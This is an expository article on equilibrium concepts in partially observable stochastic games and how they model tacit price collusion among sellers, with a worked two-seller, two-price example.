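# Equilibrium concepts in partially observable stochastic games and their use in modelling tacit collusion

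## The game, the collusion problem and a two-seller example

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several agents who act repeatedly in a changing environment, each pursuing its own reward and seeing only part of what happens. The agents could be poker players, or two shops that set their prices every week without knowing what discounts the other gives. The model draws on work in game theory from 1953 by Harold Kuhn, on games with hidden information, and by Lloyd Shapley, on stochastic games, in which the players' moves change the state of play. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) brought the model into artificial intelligence and introduced an exact method for eliminating inferior plans in games of fixed length.

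In its simplest version, an equilibrium of such a game is a set of plans, one for each agent, such that no agent gains by changing only its own plan. Economists use these equilibria to explain how rival sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to. Partial observation is central to that explanation because sellers often cannot see what their rivals charge. The question has become relevant again with pricing software and, lately, language models that set prices for sellers. Whether the old theory fits them depends on easily overlooked details of the game, such as who observes what, and when.

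### The parts of the game

Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, a companion version of the 2004 paper under the same title, list seven objects that make up the game. In a market they would be roughly these:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n (the sellers);
- a finite set of states (whether demand is strong or weak, for instance);
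- a probability distribution over the state in which the game starts;
- for each agent, a finite set of actions (the prices it can charge), with one action from every agent making up a joint action a;
- for each agent, a finite set of observations (its own sales figures, say), with one observation for every agent making up a joint observation o;
- the probabilities P(s′, o | s, a) that joint action a in state s leads to the next state s′ and to the joint observation o;
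- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a), here its profit.

In each period, all agents choose their actions simultaneously. They receive their rewards, the next state and the observations are drawn at random, and each agent sees only its own observation. Each agent has its own reward function, and the definition does not require these functions to agree or conflict. Two sellers' interests partly agree and partly conflict, because both gain when both prices are high, but each gains by undercutting the other.

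The definition also needs a rule for adding up rewards over time. Bernstein and colleagues treat only games with a known last period, in which each agent maximises the unweighted sum of its rewards (the number of periods is the horizon). Games without a last period usually use a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's reward relative to this period's. The textbook chapter *State Uncertainty* includes one in its definition. Models of collusion nearly always need one, and the example below shows why.

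Authors write the probabilities differently. Many split P into a transition part, which governs the next state, and an observation part. In *State Uncertainty* the observation depends on the new state and the actions just taken. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, let it depend on the state alone. The difference is usually just notation, but it matters in a pricing model, where observations are meant to carry some information about the rival's price. Under Liu and Zhang's convention, the modeller therefore has to include the latest prices in the state, or the sellers would learn nothing about each other.

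An agent receives a reward but may not know how large it was. In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) point out that an agent learns its reward only if its observations reveal it, directly or by implication. A thief, for example, can take a wallet without yet having looked inside. This matters in a market because a seller who knew its exact profit could often work out what the rival had charged.

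### Histories, policies and returns

An agent chooses its actions based on its private history, the sequence of its own past actions and observations, which the other agents do not see in full. After two weeks, a seller's private history might be (High, good sales, High, bad sales). A policy, which economists call a strategy, is a rule that gives the agent's action, possibly chosen at random, for each private history it could have. Under a trigger policy, a seller charges the high price until it receives a bad signal, then charges the low price for a set time or permanently. One example is to charge High until the first bad week and Low from then on.

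By the counting formula in *State Uncertainty*, a seller with two prices and two possible observations has 32,768 non-random policies in a game of only four periods. Some models reduce this number by shortening the seller's memory. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) models a market of learning sellers as a partially observable Markov game (another name for the POSG) and lets each policy depend only on the latest observation. Such a seller can punish a price cut only while the cut is still visible in its latest observation, so the choice of what an observation includes determines which kinds of retaliation the model allows.

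Once every agent has a policy, chance settles the rest, and each agent has an expected return: the average, over everything that chance might do, of

R(1) + δR(2) + δ²R(3) + …,

where R(t) is the agent's reward in period t. An agent's return depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own. An agent therefore cannot pick its best policy without some view of what the others will do.

That view is harder to form when there are several agents. A single decision-maker with noisy sensors can summarize its whole history as a belief, a set of probabilities over the hidden state, and update it after each observation. But what a rival does next week depends on the rival's private history, so a seller's belief has to cover that history as well as the hidden state, while the rival forms beliefs about the seller's history. *State Uncertainty* describes the result as agents reasoning about each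 other's reasoning without end. Bernstein and colleagues explain that this makes computation difficult because each agent may believe something different, which leaves an algorithm no single shared belief to work backwards from.

### Special cases and relatives

Several better-known models are special cases of the POSG. With one agent, the POSG is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of the single decision-maker just described. With several agents who share one reward function, it is a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP). Bernstein and colleagues tested their algorithm on a Dec-POMDP in which two nodes of a network share a broadcast channel. Messages collide if both nodes send at once, and each node gets only a noisy observation of whether a message got through. Every success counts equally for both. Two sellers may be just as poorly informed about each other,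 but the nodes, which share a reward, have no reason to exploit each other's ignorance.

If every agent observes the true state, the POSG is a stochastic game of Shapley's kind. If there is only one state, so that only the history of actions and observations changes between periods, the POSG is a repeated game with imperfect monitoring. Monitoring means what agents learn of each other's actions. It is perfect if they see the actions themselves, public if they all see the same noisy signal, and private if each sees a different one. Most of the economic theory of collusion uses one-state games. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, names collusion under secret price-cutting among the applications of the private case, and traces the mathematical difficulty of that case to the players' lack of common information, meaning that no part of the history is known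 to all of them.

The POSG is also closely related to the extensive form, the game tree of classical game theory. Kovařík and colleagues show that "unrolling" the POSG into all its possible sequences of states and actions produces the tree. Each private history then corresponds to an information set, the term that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and game theorists generally use for a set of points in the tree that the agent cannot tell apart.

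### Tacit collusion and the problem of secret price cuts

Sellers collude explicitly when they communicate and agree. Tacit collusion is pricing above the competitive level that rests on each seller's expectation of how its rivals will react, without communication or agreement. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission's competition department, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) concede that "tacit coordination" might be a better term for lawyers, because tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems, counting collusion as explicit if the sellers use a side channel to communicate and as tacit if they set prices using only public market information.

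This difference matters a great deal in law. The law firm Winston & Strawn explains that tacit collusion alone does not violate US antitrust law; a violation requires further conduct that points to an agreement. The firm quotes *Brooke Group* (1993), a case about generic cigarettes, which defines tacit collusion as a process "not in itself unlawful". In the same case, the U.S. Supreme Court found that the output and price data did not indicate that coordination had raised prices above the competitive level.

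In a market with few sellers, prices can stay well above cost even when each seller does the best it can for itself today. Ivaldi and colleagues distinguish this individual rivalry from tacit collusion. The usual competitive benchmark reflects the same distinction, because it is the equilibrium of the one-period game rather than cost. A supracompetitive price is any price above that benchmark, whatever the cause, so it is weak evidence of tacit collusion. A high price is collusive when sellers maintain it because they expect rivals to react to a price cut. On Ivaldi and colleagues' account, retaliation must cost a price-cutter enough to deter the cut, and carrying it out must be in the other sellers' own interest once the cut has happened.

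Both conditions assume that somebody notices a deviation. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, made that assumption central to the subject. He assumed that sellers in a concentrated market would like to charge the monopoly price together, and asked why they so often fail. His answer was that the arrangement has to be policed, because any member can earn more by secretly cutting its price than by keeping to the agreed one. The arrangement therefore lasts only if the others can detect cuts. Only the buyers know for certain what they paid, and they are unreliable informants because they often invent offers from a competitor to get a better deal.

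Leaks are more likely to expose a secret discount when a seller offers it to many customers. If the chance that some rival hears of any one discount is 1 in 100, then by Stigler's arithmetic a seller who gives it to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of discovery, and one who gives it to 1,000 is practically certain to be discovered. Stigler concluded that secret cuts go to large buyers and that collusion often holds against small ones. When no leak reveals a discount, sellers have to infer cheating from where customers go. But customers move for many reasons, so a seller who has lost sales cannot tell a rival's cut from bad luck or weak demand.

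Stigler calculated how much a secret price-cutter can gain before a rival suspects it. Suppose a seller suspects a rival only when the seller's loss of regular customers and the rival's share of those customers both exceed their averages by one standard deviation. Chance alone produces this about one time in ten. In a market with two sellers and 20 regular buyers, each 95 per cent likely to stay with its supplier, a secret price-cutter can then raise its sales by 6.9 per cent before it comes under suspicion. With 400 such buyers, the figure drops to 1.5 per cent. With 20 buyers who are only 80 per cent likely to stay, it rises to 12.6 per cent. The theory therefore predicts that collusion is harder to sustain when there are few buyers and they switch suppliers often.

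*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the sellers' position to that of a gambler who wonders whether a die is loaded. The gambler should lose about 15 of 50 rounds by chance but has lost 20. That could be luck, since it is only about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Losing at the same rate over 1,000 rounds would be nearly seven standard deviations above it, and no sensible person would keep playing. Sellers can also wait for more data, but if a rival really is cheating, it keeps profiting while they wait.

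Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) note that in Stigler's setting prices are private and the quantities sold are public, whereas much of the later theory assumes private quantities and a public market price. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* argues that cartels sometimes gain by withholding information from their members, though it accepts the standard view since Stigler that transparency usually seems to help sellers collude.

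### Two sellers, two prices

The smallest example of Stigler's problem has two sellers, one state and two prices, High and Low. The table gives each seller's profit per period, with seller 1's first.

| | Seller 2 charges High | Seller 2 charges Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges High** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **Seller 1 charges Low** | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

If the sellers meet only once, Low is the dominant choice, meaning that it earns more whatever the other seller does. It earns 14 instead of 10 against a rival who charges High, and 5 instead of 2 against a rival who charges Low. The one-shot game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Both sellers charge Low and earn 5 each, which is the competitive benchmark here, although each would earn 10 if both charged High.

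Now the sellers meet every period without a known end, and they see only a good or bad signal instead of each other's prices. A bad signal, such as a week of poor sales, has probability 0.1 if nobody has cut prices and 0.6 if a rival has. A seller who charges High and initially sees a 10 per cent chance of its rival cutting should raise that estimate to 40 per cent after a bad signal. If the rival either cuts every period or never does, a second bad signal in a row raises it to 80 per cent. The signal is therefore informative, but a seller who retaliates after one bad period will quite often punish an innocent rival.

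The profits in the table have to be averages, because otherwise a seller could work out the rival's price from its own profit. A seller who charged High and earned exactly 2, for example, would know that the rival had cut, and the noisy signal would be irrelevant. One way to prevent this is to let a seller who charges High earn 11.6 when the signal is good and lose 4.4 when it is bad. Its average profit is then 10 if the rival keeps to High and 2 if the rival cuts, and the profit it sees reveals no more than the signal does.

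Before the noise does any work it helps to know what the sellers could achieve without it. Suppose monitoring is perfect, and both follow the trigger policy that charges High until somebody charges Low and then charges Low for ever. A seller who keeps to High earns 10 in every period, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. A seller who cuts earns 14 once and 5 in every period after that. Keeping to High is at least as good if

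10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 5δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 14 − 9δ, so the sellers can sustain the high price when δ is at least 4/9, or about 0.44. At δ = 0.5, keeping to High is worth 20, compared with 19 for cutting the price. At δ = 0.4, keeping to High is worth 16.7, compared with 17.3 for cutting. The threat to retaliate is credible because, once the rival has switched to Low permanently, a seller earns 5 a period by charging Low and only 2 by charging High.

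Ivaldi and colleagues apply the same method to two sellers of identical goods, where the slightest undercutting wins the whole market and a price war wipes out all profit. They get a threshold of 1/2. With n such sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which is one reason collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows. The threshold in this section's example is slightly lower because a seller that cuts its price gains 4 once and loses 5 in every later period, whereas in their two-seller case the one-off gain equals the later loss per period.

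With perfect monitoring, ordinary commercial patience is more than enough to meet the condition δ ≥ 4/9 and sustain the high price. If δ reflects only the interest rate R per period, then δ = 1/(1 + R), and the condition fails only if R exceeds 125 per cent. That does not constrain sellers who change prices every week. The condition would be stricter for sellers who could change prices only once a year, because a seller who cheated would keep its advantage for twelve months before anyone could respond. They would need a monthly discount factor of about 0.935, which still corresponds to monthly interest of 7 per cent.

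The equilibrium at High depends on the open-ended horizon. If both sellers knew which period was the last, each would charge Low in it, since no retaliation could follow. Neither would then have a reason to charge High in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The calculation also shows only that High *can* be an equilibrium outcome, not that it will be. Charging Low in every period is also an equilibrium, at any δ. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory identifies the possible equilibria of an industry, including collusive ones, but does not predict which will occur.

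Sellers need more patience when they can miss a cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) derives the condition under which the threat of permanent reversion to the low price deters cuts, assuming a cut triggers reversion only with some probability ρ and an honest period never does. With the example's profits, the threshold becomes 4/(4 + 5ρ), which equals the earlier 4/9 when detection is certain (ρ = 1). At the example's detection rate of 0.6, the threshold is 4/7, about 0.57, which is still easy to meet for sellers who reprice weekly. But this formula leaves out the false alarms that occur in the example. Even if neither seller ever cuts, one period in ten produces a bad signal, and two sellers who both see it and revert to Low for good lose the high price after ten periods on average.

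## Nash, correlated and sequential equilibrium over private histories

The threshold of 4/9 came from comparing two options for a seller facing a trigger policy, keeping to High or cutting its price. When signals are noisy, a seller has many more options. It can cut after some private histories and not others, or ignore a bad signal instead of punishing the suspected cut. Equilibrium concepts differ in which of these options an agent has to compare and in what it may believe when comparing them.

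### Nash equilibrium and its existence

Nash equilibrium is the formal name for the simplest kind, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Write Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for agent i's expected return when it follows policy πᵢ and the other agents follow π₋ᵢ. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Jᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every policy π′ᵢ that it could follow instead. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, call this a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the usual name when agents hold private information. The alternatives π′ᵢ include every policy, however complicated. Two simple policies therefore form an equilibrium only if no complicated policy does better against either of them.

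Policies that form an equilibrium at one discount factor may not form one at another, and an outsider rarely knows how patient the sellers are. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies policies that remain an equilibrium at every discount factor above some level. Under perfect monitoring, the permanent trigger policy is one of these, since it is an equilibrium at every δ from 4/9 upwards.

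A game with a known last period and finite sets of states, actions and observations always has a Nash equilibrium if agents may randomise. Each agent then has a finite number of non-random policies, so the game can be written as one very large payoff table, and Nash's 1950 theorem guarantees an equilibrium for every such table. Tang and colleagues prove that a sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept defined below, also exists.

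With discounting and no last period, each agent has infinitely many policies, but an equilibrium still exists because the distant future has little effect on returns. At δ = 0.9, with average profits between 2 and 14, everything that happens after week 50 can change a seller's return by at most about 0.6. Two policies that agree for a long time therefore earn nearly the same return, and this continuity is enough for the fixed-point argument behind Nash's theorem to work.

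In a game with only one state, no theorem is needed to show that an equilibrium exists, because repeating the one-period equilibrium for ever is always an equilibrium. If a rival will charge Low whatever happens, a seller's price today doesn't affect the rival's future prices, so Low is the seller's best price every week.

### The best reply as a problem for one agent

To check the Nash condition, we hold the rival's policy fixed and look for the seller's best reply. The rival then becomes part of the environment, and the seller faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the game's state and the rival's private history.

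With two prices and two signals, there are four possible entries each week, and so more than a million possible private histories after ten weeks. Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, notes that a player's inferences about its opponents soon become complicated even when everyone follows a fairly simple policy.

The problem is smaller if the rival's policy needs only a few modes. In *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Iwasaki, Joe and colleagues (2012) write policies as finite automata, which have one action for each mode and a rule for changing mode after each signal. The seller's hidden state is then the rival's current mode. The permanent trigger policy, for example, needs only two modes, High and Low. Their program uses a standard POMDP solver to check whether an automaton is a best reply to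 itself. The check covers all possible policies, including those that no finite automaton could carry out.

The two-seller example shows how such a calculation goes. Suppose that monitoring is private, that each seller's signal depends only on the rival's price, and that the two signals are independent once the prices are fixed. Both sellers follow the permanent trigger policy. Let μ be the probability that seller 1 assigns to seller 2 still being in its High mode. If seller 1 charges High and gets a good signal, its new belief is

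μ′ = 0.9 × 0.9μ / (0.9μ + 0.4(1 − μ)).

The fraction is the probability that seller 2 charged High this week, given the good signal. The 0.9 in front of the fraction is the probability that seller 2 also got a good signal and so stays in its High mode. After a bad signal, 0.1 replaces the 0.9 inside the fraction and 0.6 replaces the 0.4. *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) derives a formula of this kind for each combination of own price and signal. A seller's own price matters because it affects the rival's signal.

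Seller 1's belief μ starts at 1, since it knows that seller 2 begins with High. A bad signal in the first week must therefore be a false alarm. The belief for the second week is 0.9 whether the first signal was good or bad, because there is a 0.1 chance that seller 2 had a false alarm of its own. A bad signal in the second week lowers the belief to 0.54 if seller 1 has kept charging High. After a long run of good signals the belief settles near 0.82, because a false alarm for seller 2 is always possible.

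On these numbers, the two trigger policies are not a Nash equilibrium. At δ = 0.9, a seller who switches to Low after a bad first week expects a return of 62.7 from then on, compared with 68.7 if it carries on as if the signal had been good. No other discount factor makes the policies an equilibrium. The seller's belief is 0.9 after either a good or a bad first week, but the policy prescribes High after a good week and Low after a bad one. Both prices can be optimal only if the seller is indifferent between the two courses of action. But another good week would then lower its belief to 0.86, at which it would prefer Low although the policy still prescribes High.

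### Beliefs about beliefs

Nash equilibrium assumes that each seller knows the others' policies, so a seller's private history determines what it believes and what it does next. This stops the regress of sellers reasoning about each other's reasoning. Seller 1 needs only probabilities over its rival's private histories, because each history determines the rival's beliefs, including its beliefs about seller 1's beliefs and every further layer.

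This assumption is strong, since two sellers who have never communicated may not know each other's policies. Interactive POMDPs drop it. An agent's hidden state then includes a model of the other agent, which may itself contain a model of the first agent, and the modeller usually stops the nesting at a fixed depth. A seller at depth zero might treat the rival's prices as random noise, while a seller at depth one assumes that its rival reasons this way. The predicted behaviour depends on the assumed depth, and the resulting policies need not be best replies to each other. Iwasaki and colleagues cite related work by Prashant Doshi and Piotr Gmytrasiewicz (2006) on subjective equilibrium, in which a player may not know its opponent's policy exactly. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz found that players with limited computing power have difficulty reaching even this equilibrium.

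### Shared random signals

Nash equilibrium lets each agent randomise on its own. Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, lets the agents tie their random choices together. A device draws a recommendation for every agent from a distribution that all of them know, and shows each agent only its own recommendation. Let q(a) be the probability that the device recommends joint action a. In a one-period game, q is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ,

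Σ q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the device might have recommended to the others. In words, an agent who hears its recommendation, and works out what the others have probably heard, does best to obey. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, with a device that tells the agents nothing useful about each other.

In a POSG, the correlation device can recommend whole policies before play begins or send new signals during the game. Liu and Zhang let policies depend on random seeds that the agents share. They look for Nash equilibria when the agents' interests coincide or are directly opposed. In the general case, which includes two sellers, they look for correlated equilibria or a weaker variant.

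If the two sellers meet only once, a shared signal adds nothing. Suppose the device sometimes tells seller 1 to charge High. With the example's profits, the condition for obeying is

−4 × q(High, High) − 3 × q(High, Low) ≥ 0,

because Low earns 4 more than High against a rival who charges High, and 3 more against one who charges Low. Probabilities cannot be negative, so both have to be zero. The same holds for seller 2, which means the device can only ever recommend Low to both. Low is dominant, and information about the rival's price cannot make a seller want to charge anything else.

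Repetition changes this because this week's prices affect future profits. Suppose monitoring is perfect, δ is 0.9 and both sellers will follow the permanent trigger policy from next week on. The table shows this week's profits plus discounted future profits.

| | Seller 2 charges High | Seller 2 charges Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges High** | 100, 100 | 47, 59 |
| **Seller 1 charges Low** | 59, 47 | 50, 50 |

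High is now the best reply to High and Low is the best reply to Low, so Low is no longer dominant and the sellers have a coordination problem that a shared signal can solve. If both see the same coin toss and charge High on heads and Low on tails, neither gains by ignoring it. Theorists also use such public draws to make punishments milder. Kandori calls this kind of payoff table a reduced game and uses it to analyse games with private monitoring. In his example, also a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the reduced game is a game of chicken, where each player does best to give way exactly when the other does not.

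Correlation can also arise without any outside device. In the private-signal example, a seller who retaliates raises the chance that its rival sees a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.6. This correlates the two private histories, even though the signals are independent given the prices. Phelan and Skrzypacz (2006), in *Private Monitoring with Infinite Histories*, conclude that play from a later date onwards is in general a correlated equilibrium, with the private histories serving as the device. Theorists can usually analyse play from any date onwards as a new game under perfect or public monitoring, but not under private monitoring.

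Phelan and Skrzypacz partly recover it by imagining a device that gives each player a fictitious past at the start, as if the game had already been running forever. They can then test whether a given pair of automata and a given device form an equilibrium, which their later paper *Beliefs and Private Monitoring* (2012) calls a correlated sequential equilibrium.

In a correlated equilibrium, information flows only from the device to the agents. In a communication equilibrium, agents also report what they have observed to a mediator, who then sends each of them a recommendation, and every agent must find it best both to report honestly and to obey. A published cost index that two sellers follow could serve as a correlation device. A trade association that collects its members' sales figures and tells them when to cut prices would be closer to a mediator.

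Such a mediator could remove much of the guesswork in the trigger example, because both sellers would switch to Low at the same time. But if one bad report starts a price war, a seller who sees a bad signal would often rather hide it and keep earning 10 a week, so the mediator needs a scheme that makes honest reporting worthwhile. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) studies players who talk directly to each other, without a mediator.

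Kandori explains that economists focus on the harder case without communication partly because antitrust law explicitly prohibits communication between colluding firms. Tacit collusion by definition involves no communication, so a theory of it can use shared random events but cannot assume that sellers report their sales to each other.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

Under the Nash condition, each agent compares whole policies once, before play begins. An agent's return does not depend on what its policy prescribes after events that never happen, so a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that the agent making it would never want to carry out.

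Take the example with perfect monitoring and add a third price, Ruin. A seller who charges it loses 5 that week, and a rival who charges anything else earns 0. Each seller plans to charge High, and to charge Ruin for ever if the other deviates. A seller who cuts its price then earns 14 once and at best nothing afterwards. Keeping to High is at least as good if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14,

which holds from δ = 2/7, or about 0.29. With permanent Low as the threat, the threshold was 4/9. At δ = 0.4, for instance, a cut paid under the old threat, but under the new one it is worth only 14, against 16.7 for keeping to High.

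The plans form a Nash equilibrium, but neither seller would carry out the punishment after a price cut by its rival. Charging Ruin for ever costs a seller 5 every week, whereas charging Low never earns it less than 0, whatever its rival does. Each seller can foresee this, so it has no reason to take the other's threat seriously.

Under perfect monitoring, game theorists solve the problem with subgame perfection. A profile of policies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the policies form a Nash equilibrium from every possible history onward. The threat of permanent Low meets this condition, but the threat of permanent Ruin does not.

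A short spell of Ruin can still be credible. Suppose that after a cut both sellers charge Ruin for one week and then return to High, and that they repeat the week of Ruin if either refuses to take part. At δ = 0.4, accepting the punishment is worth −5 + 0.4 × 16.7, or about 1.7, while refusing is worth 0 this week plus 0.4 × 1.7, or about 0.7. Each seller prefers to accept the punishment because that is the quickest way back to High. Cutting from High is worth 14.7, less than the 16.7 from keeping to it. This plan makes High a subgame-perfect outcome when δ is at least 1/3. Requiring threats to be credible therefore rules out permanent Ruin, but it does not restore the old threshold of 4/9.

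### Beliefs after unexpected events

Subgame perfection works only when all agents know the history, so that they can treat what follows as a new game. With private monitoring, they share no such history after the first period, so the only subgame is the whole game and subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) therefore follows the usual practice of using sequential equilibrium, in which every agent plays a best response after each private history, given its beliefs about what the others have seen.

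A solution now has two parts, a policy for every agent and a belief for every private history. The policies must be sequentially rational, meaning optimal from every private history onward given the belief there. Bayes' rule determines the beliefs at histories that can occur when everyone follows the policies. The rule is undefined after an event that has probability zero under the policies, because it would divide zero by zero. The concepts differ in which beliefs they allow after such events.

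| Concept | When the policy must be optimal | Beliefs after an event of probability zero |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Before play begins | None needed |
| Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium | After every private history | Any beliefs at all |
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | After every private history | Authors differ; most apply Bayes' rule again from the new belief onward, and many rule out learning from a deviation about things the deviating agent did not know |
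| Sequential equilibrium | After every private history | The limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives when all agents make every possible mistake with a tiny, shrinking probability |

Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any beliefs off the equilibrium path, which can produce strange results, as in a small game by Tang and colleagues. Independent fair coin flips assign Alice and Bob each a secret label, +1 or −1. Bob moves first and can take 0.2 for himself, which lowers Alice's payoff by 1. Alice sees whether he has done so, and then they simultaneously pick −1, 0 or +1. Bob loses 1 if they pick the same number. Alice earns 1 if she picks either 0 or Bob's label, and nothing otherwise. Her own label affects nobody's payoff.

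To deter Bob from taking the 0.2, Alice would have to keep him guessing among all three numbers. She cannot do this if her belief about his label doesn't depend on her own. Picking 0 is always safe for her, and picking +1 or −1 is equally good only if she is certain that Bob's label is that number. She can't be certain of both, so she uses at most two of the numbers, and Bob escapes by picking the third.

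Under weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, however, Alice's belief may depend on her own irrelevant label. If Bob unexpectedly takes the 0.2, she may become certain that his label equals hers. She can then choose her own label with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, so that overall she picks each number a third of the time. Bob would risk an expected loss of 1/3 for a gain of 0.2, so he doesn't take it. Since he never takes it, Bayes' rule doesn't restrict Alice's belief.

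Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, excludes this outcome. Bob does not know Alice's label, so the probability that he takes the money by mistake cannot depend on it. Her belief about his label after such a mistake must therefore be the same whichever label she has. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium has several definitions, and not all of them exclude such outcomes. Tang and colleagues report a similar result for the version that Joel Watson proposed in 2017.

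Kreps and Wilson's condition uses a sequence of policies that approaches the equilibrium policies. Each policy in the sequence gives every action positive probability after every history, so Bayes' rule determines a belief after each one. These beliefs must approach the equilibrium beliefs. Tang and colleagues show that the same condition can be stated using the returns that agents expect from each action, without beliefs.

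Sequential equilibrium lets the modeller choose which mistakes are more likely. Suppose a leaked invoice shows that one of two rivals has cut its price, without showing which, though neither would under its policy. A seller may blame either rival, depending on whose mistakes the modeller makes more likely. But the assumed mistakes are the same for everyone, so another seller with the same evidence must assign blame in the same way. Milchtaich (2023), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects to imposing "a single, arbitrary belief system" on all players and proposes a refinement that avoids it.

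### Why noise makes the refinements matter less

These distinctions matter only after a seller observes an event to which Bayes' rule does not apply, and in many models of secret price-cutting this never happens. Such models assume full support, meaning that every signal a seller could receive has positive probability under every combination of prices. The two-seller example satisfies this, since a seller can get a good or a bad signal whatever anyone charges. The condition applies to each seller's signal separately, so it also covers the case in which both sellers always see the same noisy signal, as Kandori notes for his version of the condition.

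Under full support, no signal can prove that a rival has deviated from its policy. Phelan and Skrzypacz point out that a player will therefore keep assuming that its opponents have followed theirs. It can know only of its own deviations, and it can still apply Bayes' rule after them because it knows what it did and the signals it received were possible. The argument depends on play having a first period. If play had no beginning, a player who had deviated infinitely often would have no earlier belief to start from.

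Every Nash equilibrium of such a game therefore has a sequential equilibrium with the same outcomes. To construct it, we start with the Nash policies. A seller's policy must already be optimal after any history the seller can reach by following it, because full support gives that history a positive probability and a better plan there would raise the seller's return. The policy can be suboptimal only after histories that the seller reaches by deviating from it, so we replace what it prescribes there with a best reply. This doesn't affect the rival, who never faces the replaced parts of the policy, even after a deviation of its own.

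Obara (1999), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, uses this result, for which he cites Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, to look for a Nash equilibrium instead of a sequential equilibrium, which is harder to find. Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, had announced a nearly efficient sequential equilibrium for patient players with small errors in their signals. According to Bhaskar and Obara, his proof constructed a Nash equilibrium, but the same result implies that a nearly efficient sequential equilibrium also exists.

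Bhaskar and Obara start with a trigger policy that does not specify what a seller should do after some histories, such as when it has seen a bad signal and failed to retaliate. They complete the policy with a rule that depends only on the seller's belief about its rival. The seller charges High if the probability it assigns to the rival still being in its High mode is above a threshold, and Low if it is below. The rule applies however the seller arrived at its belief, including through its own mistakes.

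Noise also rules out the permanent Ruin threat. Suppose each seller plans to charge Ruin for ever after a bad signal, and that both signals remain possible when a seller charges Ruin. Even in a week when every seller charges High, a seller gets a bad signal with probability 0.1. Eventually a seller would have to carry out the threat although nobody had cut its price, and it would then do better to charge Low. The plan therefore fails even the Nash condition, because sellers who follow it will at some point have to charge Ruin.

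The refinements matter again when a price cut can be proved, as when sellers post prices that rivals can see, unless the harshest possible punishment is itself an equilibrium. In the original two-price game, a seller who charges Low always earns at least 5, so no threat can be worse than permanent Low, which is credible. Any outcome that a Nash equilibrium can sustain in that game can therefore also be sustained by a subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (2018) uses a similar argument for a game of joint investment. Off the expected path, both players stop investing for good. Neither has a reason to resume alone, and no punishment could be harsher, so every Nash equilibrium has a sequential equilibrium with the same outcome.

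## Equilibria built on common information, and the cost of computing them

In the two-seller example, a seller can have more than a million private histories after ten weeks, and its policy has to give an action for each. Many researchers therefore look for equilibria in which agents react only to a summary of the past. These equilibria are easier to find, but the choice of summary can determine whether a model allows collusion, because a seller can punish a price cut only if its summary still records the cut.

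### Markov perfect equilibrium

The simplest summary is the current state. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole studied this summary in games where every agent sees the state and all past actions. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each agent's action depends only on the current state. The state should contain only what matters for future payoffs. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, call a variable payoff relevant to an agent if the agent's expected future return depends directly on it, with everything else fixed. A seller's costs or stock would qualify, but last month's price would qualify only if customers still react to it.

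An agent may use more of the history, but it gains nothing by doing so if the others react only to the state. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, use this to justify focusing on Markov perfect equilibria, since an agent may be using the past only because the other agent does. But this also describes collusion, in which a seller punishes last week's price cut because it expects its rival to react to the cut too. The argument shows that Markov policies are consistent with each other, but it gives no reason to expect sellers to choose them.

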